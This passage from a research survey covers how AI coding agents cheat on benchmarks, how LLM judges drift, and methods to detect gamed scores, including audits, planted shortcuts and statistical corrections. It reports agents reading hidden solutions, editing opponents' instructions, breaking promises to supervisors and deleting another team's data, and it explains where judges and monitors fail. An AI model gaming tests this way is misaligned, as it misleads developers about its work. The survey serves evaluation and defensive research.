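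Finally, audits differ in what they count. Kouremetis and colleagues cite DeepSWE, another audit of SWE-bench Pro, which flagged 18–25% of Claude Opus passes, compared with the 63% that Cursor found. The two figures may be compatible, because DeepSWE's covers only solutions taken from the version history, while Cursor's covers any known solution the agent retrieved.

### Do more capable models cheat more?

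Rogero notes that three studies of coding agents disagree about whether more capable models cheat more. Cursor found that they generally do, except for OpenAI's GPT models. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) found the same trend, but with Claude models as the exception. *SpecBench* (2026), which uses long coding tasks, found less cheating overall among more capable models.

The choice of tasks may explain some of the disagreement. The tasks in ImpossibleBench have no honest solution that passes the tests, so an agent can pass only by cheating. A stronger model's extra skill can't help it solve these tasks honestly, but may help it find a way around the tests. When an honest solution exists, a stronger model needs a shortcut less often, which could produce the opposite trend in SpecBench.

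This doesn't explain why the exceptions all come from one developer. Differences in training are a more likely reason. AISI found no clear link between capability and cheating in the five models it tested, and also attributes much of the variation to training. Thaman compared DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which share an architecture and initial training. V3, which then learned mainly from examples, cheated in 0.6% of cases, while R1-Zero, which was then trained with reinforcement learning, cheated in 13.9%. Their later training also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Rogero describes more direct evidence from OpenAI and Apollo Research, who tested what o3 does when human instructions conflict with the grader. The model favoured the grader, more strongly as training progressed.

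Kouremetis and colleagues found no systematic relationship between cheating and the share of puzzles a model solved cleanly. However, every cheated pass lowers the number of clean ones, which distorts that comparison. The number of clean passes after the strictest instruction is a fairer measure of ability, because little cheating remained. Across the 22 models, it correlates with the original rate of attempted cheating at only about 0.2, which could easily be chance.

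Even if more capable models don't cheat more often, AISI warns that they may find methods that are harder to detect and do more harm when they work.

### The newest models

In early December 2026, news reports said that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat far less than their rivals. The reports were based on the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a set of safety tests from the AI security company Gray Swan. Its reward-hacking test covers 20 models and measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so they don't end up in training data.

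*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models from those two companies have the seven lowest rates. The table combines Gray Swan's published rates with others that the Ukrainian news site InternetUA reports in *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
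|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The large gaps are hard to explain by chance, but the small ones are weaker evidence that the models differ. With 25 scenarios, a model that always cheated in one and never in the others would score 4%, so a single scenario could account for the difference between Claude and GPT-6.2.

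Gray Swan's definition is also broader than CAISI's. According to Faisal, it includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. That is harmful, but it differs from copying a flag from the web, so these rates aren't comparable with Dreadnode's or AISI's.

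The news reports compare the two companies with their rivals rather than with their own earlier models. Anthropic's models had the highest rate of attempted cheating in Dreadnode's study when there was no instruction (44.2%), but the tasks were too different to conclude that Anthropic has since reduced the problem. Both of Google's Gemini 4 models did far better than the older Gemini 3.8 Flash on the same test, though the models may also differ in size and purpose.

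An agent that rarely cheats alone may cheat often in a group. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, which may have suggested that only passing mattered, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. But agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat, and 94% cheated if they saw that the teammate's work had been accepted. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% cheated. On new problems, with no teammates' work to see, 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had seen an empty record.

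## What happens to scores when the judge or the environment changes?

Comparing a new model's score with an older model's score from an earlier date is fair only if the test has stayed the same. Drift is a change in scores that comes from the test rather than from the quality of the models' work. It has four sources: a new or updated judge model, new criteria, a changed environment, and outputs that no longer resemble those used to validate the judge.

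### A six-point gain that no model earned

Suppose a developer has 500 saved answers. An old judge passes 310 of them (62%) and a new judge passes 340 (68%). The answers are identical, so the six-point difference comes from the judge. Now suppose the developer tests one model in January with the old judge and its successor in June with the new one. If the successor is no better, the report will still show a rise from 62% to 68%. If it is somewhat worse, the change of judge may hide the decline.

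The pass rates also don't show which judge is more accurate. Suppose 60% of the answers are good, and the old judge accepts 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones, for a pass rate of 62% (54% + 8%). A new judge that accepts every good answer and 20% of the bad ones is more accurate, and its pass rate is 68% (60% + 8%). But a judge that accepts 90% of the good answers and 35% of the bad ones also has a pass rate of 68% (54% + 14%), and it is less accurate than the old one.

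### When the judge changes

In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) kept the answers fixed and changed only the judge. They compared four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive MiniMax releases, M2 to M2.7. They ran 18 tests between neighbouring versions on three datasets of paired answers. Only the step from the 1.7B to the 4B Qwen3 model gave a gain that was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, and only on two of the three datasets. On LLMBar, a set of pairs designed to mislead judges, that step raised accuracy from 46.3% to 61.7%.

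Neighbouring MiniMax releases never differed by more than 2.2 points. On PandaLM, another of the datasets, the 32B Qwen3 judge was no more accurate than the 1.7B one (76.9% against 77.9%). But judges with similar accuracy can still give different verdicts. Two judges that each get 80% of pairs right could disagree on as many as 40% if they make their mistakes on different pairs.

Taking several votes from the same judge doesn't help much either. If a judge is right 70% of the time and its errors are independent, a majority of five votes is right 84% of the time. In practice, a judge tends to repeat its mistakes. On LLMBar, the correlation between errors in repeated votes was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 judges, where 1 would mean the votes were always wrong on the same items. Five votes raised the 1.7B judge's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Yang and colleagues found that juries of different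 models also did worse than they would have with independent errors.

A new judge may also be stricter or more lenient than the old one while ordering the answers about equally well. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had language models mark 977 Portuguese practice essays from 0 to 1,000 and compared the results with human marks. The study covered five changes of version:

| Old judge → new judge | Change in average mark | Correlation with human marks, old → new |
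|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | +45 | 0.51 → 0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −133 | 0.51 → 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −19 | 0.55 → 0.56 |
| Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.47 → 0.50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B → Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | 0.50 → 0.53 |

Switching from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 would have lowered the marks of a school's pupils by 133 points even if their writing had not changed. The correlations would not have shown this drop, because a shift in the overall level does not affect them. A second measure of agreement, which is partly sensitive to the level, changed reliably in four of the five cases.

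The signs in the table also show that newer judges aren't always harsher, contrary to a common assumption. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested that assumption on research proposals drawn from machine-learning conference submissions. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation, while GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4. Giving both versions of a judge the same facts about each proposal barely narrowed the gaps, so the newer model's extra knowledge probably didn't cause them.

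The worst case was a minor update to Mistral Small, from version 3.1 to 3.2. The new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote specific comments on each one, and when asked only to list defects, it found more in flawed proposals than in sound ones. It failed to turn that assessment into a score. Rewording the prompt restored some of the spread in scores, and the same model's scores for code reviews did not cluster on a single value.

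After this update, 59% of the proposals in the top 30% were different. That overstates the update's effect, because the old judge's ranking was already unstable. The update added 14 percentage points of turnover compared with scoring the proposals twice with the same version. By the same measure, the change from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4 added 35 points.

### When the criteria change

People also revise what they want a judge to look for. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed nine practitioners building automatic checks for a language model's output. In the main task, the model extracted named entities, such as companies, from 100 tweets. Participants marked outputs as good or bad, and a tool called EvalGen searched for checks that matched their marks.

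The researchers found that people needed criteria to grade the outputs, but that grading also changed their criteria. They called this criteria drift. Five participants wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and also reinterpreted their existing criteria. For example, two people at first rejected any output containing an entity that wasn't a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to accept those in which most entities were proper nouns. One of them twice gave a bad mark to an output just to be consistent with earlier marks.

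If a grader relaxes a rule halfway through, the pass rate rises even though the outputs are no better. The earlier outputs then need regrading before the two halves can be compared. The study by Shankar and colleagues was small and qualitative, so it shows that criteria drift occurs but not how far it typically moves scores.

Later work has found the same behaviour. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), both domain experts and lay users adapted their criteria after seeing outputs. The paper raises the possibility that this was a response to the peculiarities of those outputs rather than real drift. If so, criteria refined on one model's answers may be a poor test of another's. *Aligning Human and LLM Judgments* (2024) found that some people made their criteria more specific and others more general, so revisions needn't always make a test harder. *Who's Keeping Score?*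 (2026) treats criteria as emerging from the outputs and presents a tool that builds scoring rules by comparing outputs with different scores.

A small change to a judge's instructions can change its scores a lot. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) had a Gemini model rescore about 1,500 summaries with a stricter prompt, which told it to choose the lower mark when in doubt. The average overall score fell by 23 points out of 100, and only 26% of the summaries kept their original score. Keeping the prompt fixed prevents this. But Feuer and colleagues found that judges don't always follow their rubrics closely, so a new judge may still apply the same prompt differently.

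### When the environment changes

The simulated customer is part of the environment too. In Seshadri and colleagues' τ-bench comparison, using a different model to play the customer changed the same agent's score by about nine points.

Correcting faulty tasks can change scores even more. The *Benchmark* page for τ-bench's airline tasks on Princeton's HAL, an agent leaderboard, lists known problems in 24 of the 50 tasks, such as wrong answer keys, contradictory policies, and requests that were impossible because they involved past dates. HAL now bases its main results on the other 26 tasks and has recomputed every measure for them. For example, an agent that solved 20 of the 26 sound tasks and passed 6 of the 24 faulty ones would score 52% on the original set and 77% on the cleaned one.

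Yao and colleagues' τ-bench has several corrected versions, so a score means little unless the version is reported. *SABER* (2025) found that faulty tasks were holding scores down and introduced τ-bench Verified. In March 2026, the benchmark's maintainers released τ³-bench, which has more than 75 task fixes according to Future AGI's *tau bench explained*.

Scores can also change when a benchmark's scoring rules are revised. FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, tests whether an agent's code is good enough to add to a real project. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page says that this version gives zero to runs flagged for unfair internet use. If an agent had earned full marks that way in a tenth of its runs, this rule alone would lower its score by ten points. Epoch AI lists version 2.0 results separately, which avoids presenting the revision as a change in the models. Cognition's *Introducing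 FrontierCode* reports 81% fewer grading errors than other leading benchmarks, but that figure describes the original version and needs to be checked again after each revision.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) lists two scoring changes for its game-based tests and new versions of several games, all announced on one day in April 2026. The human baseline for each level became the median player instead of the second-best, and the maximum score rose from 1.0 to 1.15 times the baseline. Both scoring changes can raise an agent's score even if it plays the same way.

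Time limits also affect scores, and Terminal-Bench (2025) withdrew a company's score because the company's submission had changed the time allowed for tasks. The benchmark also lets agents use the internet, so it can become easier without any revision when someone publishes a solution. Its *leaderboard integrity update* now gives zero to runs that find solutions online, which again makes old and new scores hard to compare. The most direct way to measure the effect of any such change is to run the same agent on both versions.

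### When the outputs change

A judge can become less accurate without changing, because its validation covers only the mistakes that models were making at the time. This year's models may make fewer errors than last year's but explain them better, which makes them harder to spot. The judge's false-positive rate on the old answers is then a poor guide to its rate on the new ones. The earlier experiments showed that reinforcement learning against the judge causes this kind of shift, but it can also happen when nobody trains against the judge.

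Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, tested this with olympiad-style maths problems. They divided models into a weaker, mostly older group, which solved 17–26% of the problems, and a stronger group, which solved 42–50%. They trained judges on answers from one group and tested them on both. Each test item paired a right answer with a wrong one from the same model.

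Every judge trained on answers from the older, weaker models was less accurate on answers from the newer, stronger ones. Strong models' answers may be harder to judge, but the mismatch between training and test answers also matters, since judges trained on the stronger models' answers usually did worse on the weaker models' answers. On the stronger models' answers, judges trained on that group always beat judges trained on the weaker group, by up to 7.6 percentage points. They were also nearly as good at judging the weaker models' answers, and sometimes better.

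These judges had 8 to 24 billion parameters and were specially trained, so the size of the effect may differ for a large general-purpose model prompted to judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found evidence of a similar problem in safety testing. Safety judges' agreement with human labels fell to near chance on outputs unlike those used to validate the judges, though the test contained only outputs that another judge had already flagged.

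### Re-scoring a frozen anchor set

The standard remedy for a change of judge is an anchor set, a fixed collection of answers that both the old and new judges score. In the opening example, the anchors are the 500 stored answers. The new judge scores them six points higher than the old one, so a June score of 68% corresponds to about 62% on the January scale.

The correction has its own margin of error. Suppose there are only 200 anchors, and the new judge passes 24 answers the old one failed and fails 12 the old one passed. The difference is still six points, but the 95% margin of error is also about six points either way. With 2,000 anchors and the same proportions, the margin would be just under two points.

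Human labels on the anchors allow continuous monitoring of a judge. Li simulated a product whose answers a judge scores one after another. After every few answers, the current judge also scores one randomly chosen anchor. The anchors are frozen, so a decline in the product can't affect them. If the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels changes, the judge must have changed.

A common way to watch for such a change is to run a statistical test at the 5% level after every new score. This gave false alarms in 75% of Li's simulations in which nothing had changed. Each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so 27 independent tests would have a 75% chance of at least one. Li's method instead places imaginary bets that the judge has changed. It keeps two accounts for each of five criteria, one betting that the judge has become stricter and the other that it has become more lenient.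 If the judge hasn't changed, no account grows on average, and each has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 times its starting value. Raising an alarm only when an account reaches that level therefore limits the total risk of a false alarm to 10%, however often the developer checks.

With 200 anchors and one re-scored for every five new answers, the method detected a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs on assistant answers and 50 of 60 on summaries. With 50 anchors and one re-scored for every 20 new answers, it detected the switch in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset. Too few anchors can also lead to the wrong diagnosis. When Li made a judge much harsher, the smaller set reacted so slowly that the method attributed the fall in scores to the product in 48 of 60 runs on assistant answers.

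Anchors correct averages much better than individual scores. In Sunkavalli's study, calibrating each version on 100 human-marked essays reduced the false 133-point decline to almost zero on average, and to within 13 points of zero in 95% of simulated cases. But across the judges, the typical error on a single essay fell only from 191 points to 160. After calibration, one of the harshest judges still put 26% of essays on the wrong side of a 600-point pass mark.

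Subtracting a constant fails when the shift in scores depends on the quality of the answer. Zhang and Yang found that Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals but more lenient on strong ones. Even a flexible conversion from old scores to new ones can't separate two answers that the old judge scored equally. They propose an audit of about 200 judge calls before any switch. The developer should reject the new judge if its scores bunch at one value, and should keep the old judge or rescore everything if the order of the answers has changed by more than the judges' ordinary inconsistency. Calibration is enough only if the change is in the overall level of the scores.

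The result also depends on which anchors the developer chooses. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 standard deviations on Zhang and Yang's 48 anchors, but by 0.73 on the larger pool of proposals. For Gemma, the anchors overestimated the shift, which was 0.30 on the anchors and 0.11 on the pool.

Comparing two judges also requires access to both. Claude Sonnet 4 became unavailable to Sunkavalli partway through the study, before marking the English essays. A developer who stored the old judge's scores on the anchors can still compare them with a new judge's, but can't add new anchors.

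Developers can use frozen anchor answers to detect that a judge has changed, but not that an unchanged judge has become worse at assessing the latest models. To detect that, they eventually need to add recent answers with new human labels. If people's standards have changed since the old anchors were labeled, those anchors need new labels too. Otherwise, a judge that follows the new standard will appear to have drifted.

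## How can gamed scores be detected?

Frozen anchors reveal when a judge has changed, but not whether an agent gamed its score. Evaluators can check for gaming before a test, during training and afterwards, and can build checks into the test itself.

### Baselines that ought to fail

The easiest check is to submit something that deserves no credit, such as an empty answer, a constant answer or an agent that does nothing. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, ran an agent that returned only empty responses on τ-bench's airline tasks. This agent passed 38% of the tasks, while a GPT-4o agent had scored 35%.

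In 19 of the 50 airline tasks, the customer wants something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The correct outcome is an unchanged database, so an agent that does nothing passes. Only the other 31 tasks require the agent to accomplish anything, so an evaluator should report the two groups separately. An agent that did nothing except paste the whole database into its replies would pass 40% of tasks, because a few tasks only check whether a reply contains certain text.

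Evaluators should also run a known correct solution. If it fails, the task may be impossible. In *Incident-Arena*, Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) ran both checks on each of their 20 tasks, in which agents repair live software, and had other agents try to cheat. They found that none of twelve similar benchmarks documented both checks.

Baselines miss flaws that an agent must act to exploit. To find more of these, Zhu and colleagues wrote the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which covers task validity, outcome validity and reporting. Task validity means that only an agent with the ability being tested can solve the task, and outcome validity means that a pass shows the agent did the task. The checklist asks, for example, whether the agent can access the answers and whether there is evidence that an LLM judge is accurate. Of ten popular benchmarks, seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws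 in outcome validity, and none met all the reporting criteria.

KernelBench tasks involve writing programs that run on graphics chips. The benchmark tests these programs on random numbers, but always in arrays of the same shape and memory layout. When Zhu and colleagues rechecked programs from an earlier study, they found that the benchmark had overstated the share of correct ones by 31 percentage points. They also cite research on SWE-bench Verified in which incorrect fixes passed the unit tests on 5.2% of tasks. This made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions wrong because the scores were so close.

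### Editing answers to test the judge

Evaluators can test a model that grades answers by giving it edited ones. The Judge Reliability Harness, an open-source tool from the research organisation RAND (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026), uses a language model to edit answers whose correct labels are known. Some edits, such as adding blank lines or paraphrasing, keep the meaning, so the judge's verdict should stay the same. Other edits reverse the correct verdict, for example by making a good answer break the rubric.

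The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick as judges. The table shows how often the judges gave the expected verdict, averaged over the four. They gave a yes-or-no safety verdict on FORTRESS and HarmBench, and an essay mark from 1 to 6 on PERSUADE.

| Test | FORTRESS | HarmBench | PERSUADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated answer, no edit | 83% | 68% | 38% |
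| Changed layout (three kinds) | 73–83% | 50–62% | 35–53% |
| Paraphrase | 58% | 72% | 60% |
| Reversed verdict | 50% | 63% | Not tested |

The reversed verdicts matter most for gaming. On FORTRESS, the judges got half of them right, no better than chance. Dev and colleagues conclude that layout changes do more damage than wording changes, but their essay results support this only weakly. The judges gave unedited essays the expected mark only 38% of the time, so layout probably didn't cause most of the failures. On FORTRESS, paraphrasing did more damage than layout changes. Most tests also used only 10 to 16 answers, so a few answers could account for many of these differences.

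The tool can also edit transcripts of agents' runs. Of 16 transcripts with an inserted violation, GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama each missed two, and Claude Opus 4.5, which replaced Sonnet in this test, missed five. Gemini wrongly flagged four of 16 transcripts that the tool had edited to comply with the rubric, and the other models wrongly flagged one each. This kind of test takes more work because human reviewers had to correct 14 of the 16 transcripts with violations before using them.

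These edits are all ordinary variations, not attacks. A judge could handle them well and still accept a lone colon as a correct answer, so a developer who plans to train against the judge should also test it on such attacks.

### Signal and noise in a reward

A judge that supplies a reward also needs to separate answers to the same prompt by more than its own inconsistency. A developer can check this by having the judge score each answer several times and comparing two variances:

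signal share = V_answers / (V_answers + V_repeats / k)

V_answers is the variance of the answers' underlying average scores, V_repeats is the variance between repeated scores of the same answer, and k is the number of scores averaged to produce the reward. Suppose the answers' averages have a standard deviation of half a mark, and repeated scores of the same answer have a standard deviation of one mark. With a single score per answer, the signal share is 0.25 / (0.25 + 1) = 20%. GRPO rescales the rewards within each group, so the policy would receive advantages of the usual size even though 80% of their variance was noise. Averaging four scores raises the signal share to 0.25 / (0.25 + 1/4) = 50%. The developer can collect the extra scores or drop prompts with a low signal share.

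Some judges always give identical text the same score, so repeating the request reveals no noise. For these judges, the developer should use reformatted or paraphrased copies instead. But this screen can't detect a consistent bias, because such a bias counts as signal. Qwen 3 8B, which is highly repeatable but strongly favors answers in one position, could pass it easily.

### A second measure during training

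At each training checkpoint, the developer can grade the policy's answers to a fixed set of held-out prompts, using a more trusted measure that never supplies the reward. If the reward keeps rising while the trusted score falls, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments, the policy is probably exploiting the judge.

The developer needs relatively few gold grades, but a small sample can hide a slow decline. With 200 answers and a pass rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about seven percentage points. Using the same prompts at each checkpoint usually makes a decline easier to detect, because differences in prompt difficulty then cancel out.

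The method fails when the gold judge shares the training judge's flaw, as happened with Liu and colleagues' deceptive Llama policy. That policy's gold score climbed slowly for hundreds of steps and then jumped, so a sudden rise in both judges' scores is a good reason to read a sample of the answers.

Adding judges from other companies helps only if they make different mistakes, and the panel of judges from three model families in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* often made the same mistakes. An answer key or careful human labels provide more independent evidence, even if they cover only some of the prompts.

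### Auditing transcripts

After a test, an evaluator can examine how an agent got its result. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) audited 3,810 passing runs on five agent benchmarks. It calls a pass unearned if the agent didn't show the ability the task was meant to test.

An agent can get an unearned pass without cheating. In one case, an agent wrote all seven tests it had been asked for but put them in a new file instead of the required one, and the verifier didn't detect this. The researchers counted a pass as a violation only if there was evidence that the agent had knowingly used an illegitimate method and had affected or tried to affect its grade. In one violation, an agent that knew the first six characters of the correct answer invented a constant that made its own output start with them.

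The audit begins with a program that flags any use of version history, outside websites or files related to grading. If the agent used version history, the program also checks whether the submission contains what the agent found there. An LLM judge then reads every run, flagged or not. If the first judge considers the pass legitimate, a second judge looks for a violation without seeing that verdict. If the first judge considers the pass unearned, the second judge tests the evidence. A different model settles disagreements, and this changed 7.9% of cases.

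The table shows the results for SWE-Bench Pro, as shares of the passed tasks that the researchers compared.

| Model | Violations | Other unearned passes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 1.9% | 27.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.3% | 1.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 4.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24.5% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 73.5% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 11.1% | 0% |

An audit that looked only for deliberate cheating would have missed nearly all of GPT-5.1 Codex's unearned passes. Violation rates on the other four benchmarks were at most 13%.

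The newest models also pass fewer tasks, but this explains little of the drop in violations. On the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed, Fable 5 had 24 violations and Fable 5.1 had four. A more serious problem is that Luo and colleagues did not give all the models the same access to version history and the internet, so the newest models may have had fewer opportunities to cheat.

### Who audits the auditor?

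To check their pipeline, two of the researchers independently labelled 39 runs. They agreed on 34 (87%) about whether the pass was legitimate, but κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.25. That κ implies about 83% agreement by chance, which happens when nearly all the runs get the same label. When they also had to separate violations from other unearned passes, they agreed on 31 runs (κ = 0.54). One researcher was consistently stricter than the other.

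The pipeline matched the human label on all 31 of these runs. But this comparison leaves out the eight runs on which the people disagreed, which are probably the hardest to judge. The sample is also small, so a pipeline that was wrong on 5% of runs would still have about a one in five chance of getting all 31 right.

An LLM judge used to audit scores needs checking too, because it can miss violations, as the judges in RAND's test did. A second model may catch some of the auditor's mistakes, but it can also miss the same violations.

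An auditor that reads the transcript has an advantage over a judge that sees only the final answer, because the transcript records the agent's actions. If the auditor reports that an agent opened a solution file, a person or a program can check the transcript for the command. Claims about what the agent intended are harder to verify, so audits are likely to be more reliable for copied solutions than for subtler forms of gaming.

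People should also review a random sample of the passes that the auditor accepted. Checking only the flagged runs, as CAISI did, removes false alarms but doesn't find what the auditor missed. Evaluators can also use the sample to correct the overall rate statistically.

### Planting shortcuts

Evaluators can detect gaming without an auditor by planting a shortcut and having a program record whether the agent uses it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) did this with 21 text games, including Wordle and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The agent had access to files, some of which contained the solution or revealed a bug in the game. One version of Tower of Hanoi, for example, allowed a player to put a larger disk on a smaller one. In two-player games, the agent could read or edit its opponent's instructions.

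A run of three games counted as a hack if the agent used a shortcut in any of them. Hack rates, averaged over the four kinds of shortcut, ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. Across the twelve models tested, bugs had the highest rate (34.8%) and editing the opponent's instructions had the lowest (3.8%). Some agents may have triggered a bug by accident. But in a separate Wordle experiment, models that opened the solution file once almost always did so again in later games, which is hard to explain as an accident.

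In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) applied the same idea to 89 command-line tasks. They put the reference solution and the tests in a folder called "admin", and a monitor recorded every time an agent read or changed one of these files. The table shows the share of runs in which this happened, grouped by what the agent had been told.

| Model | No warning | Avoid unintended solutions | Don't open solutions or tests | Don't read "admin" |
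|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 1.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

The vague warning is the most realistic of these instructions, because a developer can't name a flaw that nobody has found yet. It roughly halved the rate for four of the models. Gemini's rate rose, but with fewer than 90 runs per condition the rise could be due to chance.

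The monitor reliably detects whether a model accessed the files, but opening a file isn't always cheating. A note in the folder described its contents but didn't forbid reading them. Claude Opus 5 read the tests for one task, said so in its final report and offered to redo the work without them. GLM-5.2, by contrast, had been told not to read the folder's contents and reasoned that running the scripts might still be allowed.

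The monitor's main limitation is that it detects only planted shortcuts, so Roth and colleagues treat their rates as lower bounds on reward hacking in these runs. The rates aren't lower bounds for the original benchmark, which has no planted folder. They may not predict other kinds of cheating either. Of four models that the researchers also tested on ImpossibleBench, GLM-5.2 opened the planted files most often but cheated least on the impossible tasks.

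### Does the model follow the grader or the developer?

A model that behaves well only because it believes the grader rewards good behaviour could look the same, in its scores and transcripts, as a model that shares the developer's aims. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, distinguished between the two by changing what a model believes about its grader.

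Stating the grader's preference in the prompt isn't reliable, because a model may suspect a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 did so and wrote its code in the style that users preferred. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, instead fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. One copy learned, for instance, that the grader wanted double quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership wanted single ones. The other learned the reverse. They then compared the copies:

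gap = R(grader wants X, leadership wants Y) − R(grader wants Y, leadership wants X)

R is how often a copy does X, so a positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The grader's and the leadership's preferences must conflict because a model that learns only the grader's preference may assume the leadership shares it.

To validate the method, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified whom each model was trained to please, although the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks.

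They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one coding task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool, but then needs the tool to finish. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.

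The method also picked out models that other researchers had trained to reward-hack. On a test of coding style, this training raised the average gap in favour of the grader from 33 to 86 points for the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5.

This method measures a model's tendency to game the kinds of task tested, mostly coding, but can't establish whether a particular score was gamed. It also requires the ability to fine-tune the model. The coding-style tests alone used 36 fine-tuned copies of each o3 version, so most outside evaluators can't run the full procedure.

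## How can judge errors be corrected statistically?

An evaluator who knows how often a judge is wrong can correct its average score. People label a small sample of answers, and the evaluator uses the differences between their labels and the judge's verdicts to adjust the score on thousands of other answers. This works for averages such as pass rates and win rates, but it doesn't show which individual verdicts are wrong, so it can't correct the rewards based on them.

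### Correcting a pass rate

The correction needs two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of good answers that the judge accepts. Specificity is the share of bad answers that it rejects, or 1 minus the false-positive rate. If θ is the true share of good answers, the judge's pass rate is

pass rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

The first term is the good answers it accepts and the second is the bad ones. Solving for θ gives

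θ = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is using an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applied it to LLM judges.

If a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.6, and a model is right 60% of the time, the judge passes 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 70% of the model's answers. The formula returns (0.70 + 0.6 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.6 − 1) = 60%, the model's true accuracy.

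Suppose a second model is right only 55% of the time but has learned to give wrong answers that the judge often accepts, so the judge's specificity on its answers is 0.4. The judge passes 0.55 × 0.9 + 0.45 × 0.6 = 76.5% of them. An evaluator who reuses the first model's calibration gets (0.765 − 0.4) / 0.5 = 73%. The worse model leads by 6.5 points on raw scores, and the correction doubles that lead to 13 points. If the evaluator collected fresh labels on the second model's answers, they would find the lower specificity, and the formula would return 55%.

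Lee and colleagues assume that the judge's error rates are the same on the labelled answers as on the rest. They allow the share of good answers to differ between the two sets, which is useful when the labels are old. But gaming the judge changes its error rates. The training in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* cut one judge's specificity from 0.56 to 0.07. A judge with that specificity accepts 93% of incorrect answers, so its verdicts favour correct answers only if it accepts more than 93% of those.

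The correction also makes the result less precise, because it divides every sampling error by sensitivity + specificity − 1 (Youden's J). In the example J is 0.5, so errors double. Lee and colleagues therefore asked when it is better to ignore the judge and average the human labels. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least about 0.85 for the corrected score to be more precise than that average, even with unlimited judged answers. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier task for a judge, GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

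### Prediction-powered inference

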